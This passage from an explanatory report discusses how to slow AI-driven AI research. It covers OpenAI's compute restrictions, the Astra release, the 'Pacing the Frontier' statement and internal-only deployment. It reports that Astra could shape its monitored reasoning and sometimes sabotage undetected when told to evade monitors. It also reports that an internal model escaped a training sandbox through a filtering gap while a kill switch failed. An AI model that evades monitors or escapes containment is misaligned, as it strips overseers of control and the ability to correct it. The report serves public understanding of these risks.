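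When one model is restricted, researchers can use the freed chips to improve other models or develop methods that they later apply to the restricted one. Limiting one class of models is therefore a poor way to slow the whole process of AI improving AI, although restricting the most capable model can still reduce danger. OpenAI concluded that discussions of pace should consider where the freed computing power goes.

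The slowdown was also short. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the stricter controls, and confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The framework called for a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so a release was compatible with it, but OpenAI decided what was adequate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also reports that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When researchers told Astra to evade those monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

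Later that month, OpenAI again paused training on its most powerful models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model had escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, and that a kill switch had failed. People could still stop the training despite that failure.

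### Slowing down together

A company that stops alone may lose its position to a rival that carries on. In 2026, about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

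Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that the signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The request was for tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible, so people could sign it whether or not they wanted to slow down immediately. Many signatories were leading the work they wanted to be able to slow. Their direct experience of competition makes their concern about it more credible, but their signatures did not commit their companies to anything.

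OpenAI has also called for companies to act collectively and for governments to support them by changing incentives and helping with monitoring. In September it wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It was still working towards an automated AI researcher, which it argued could also work on safety.

Without a coordinated slowdown, a company could still keep a dangerous model for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse of the model, but inside the company is where the model could most affect its successors, by writing training data, grading answers and changing code. Fewer outsiders could also study it. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release them. It also introduced alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.
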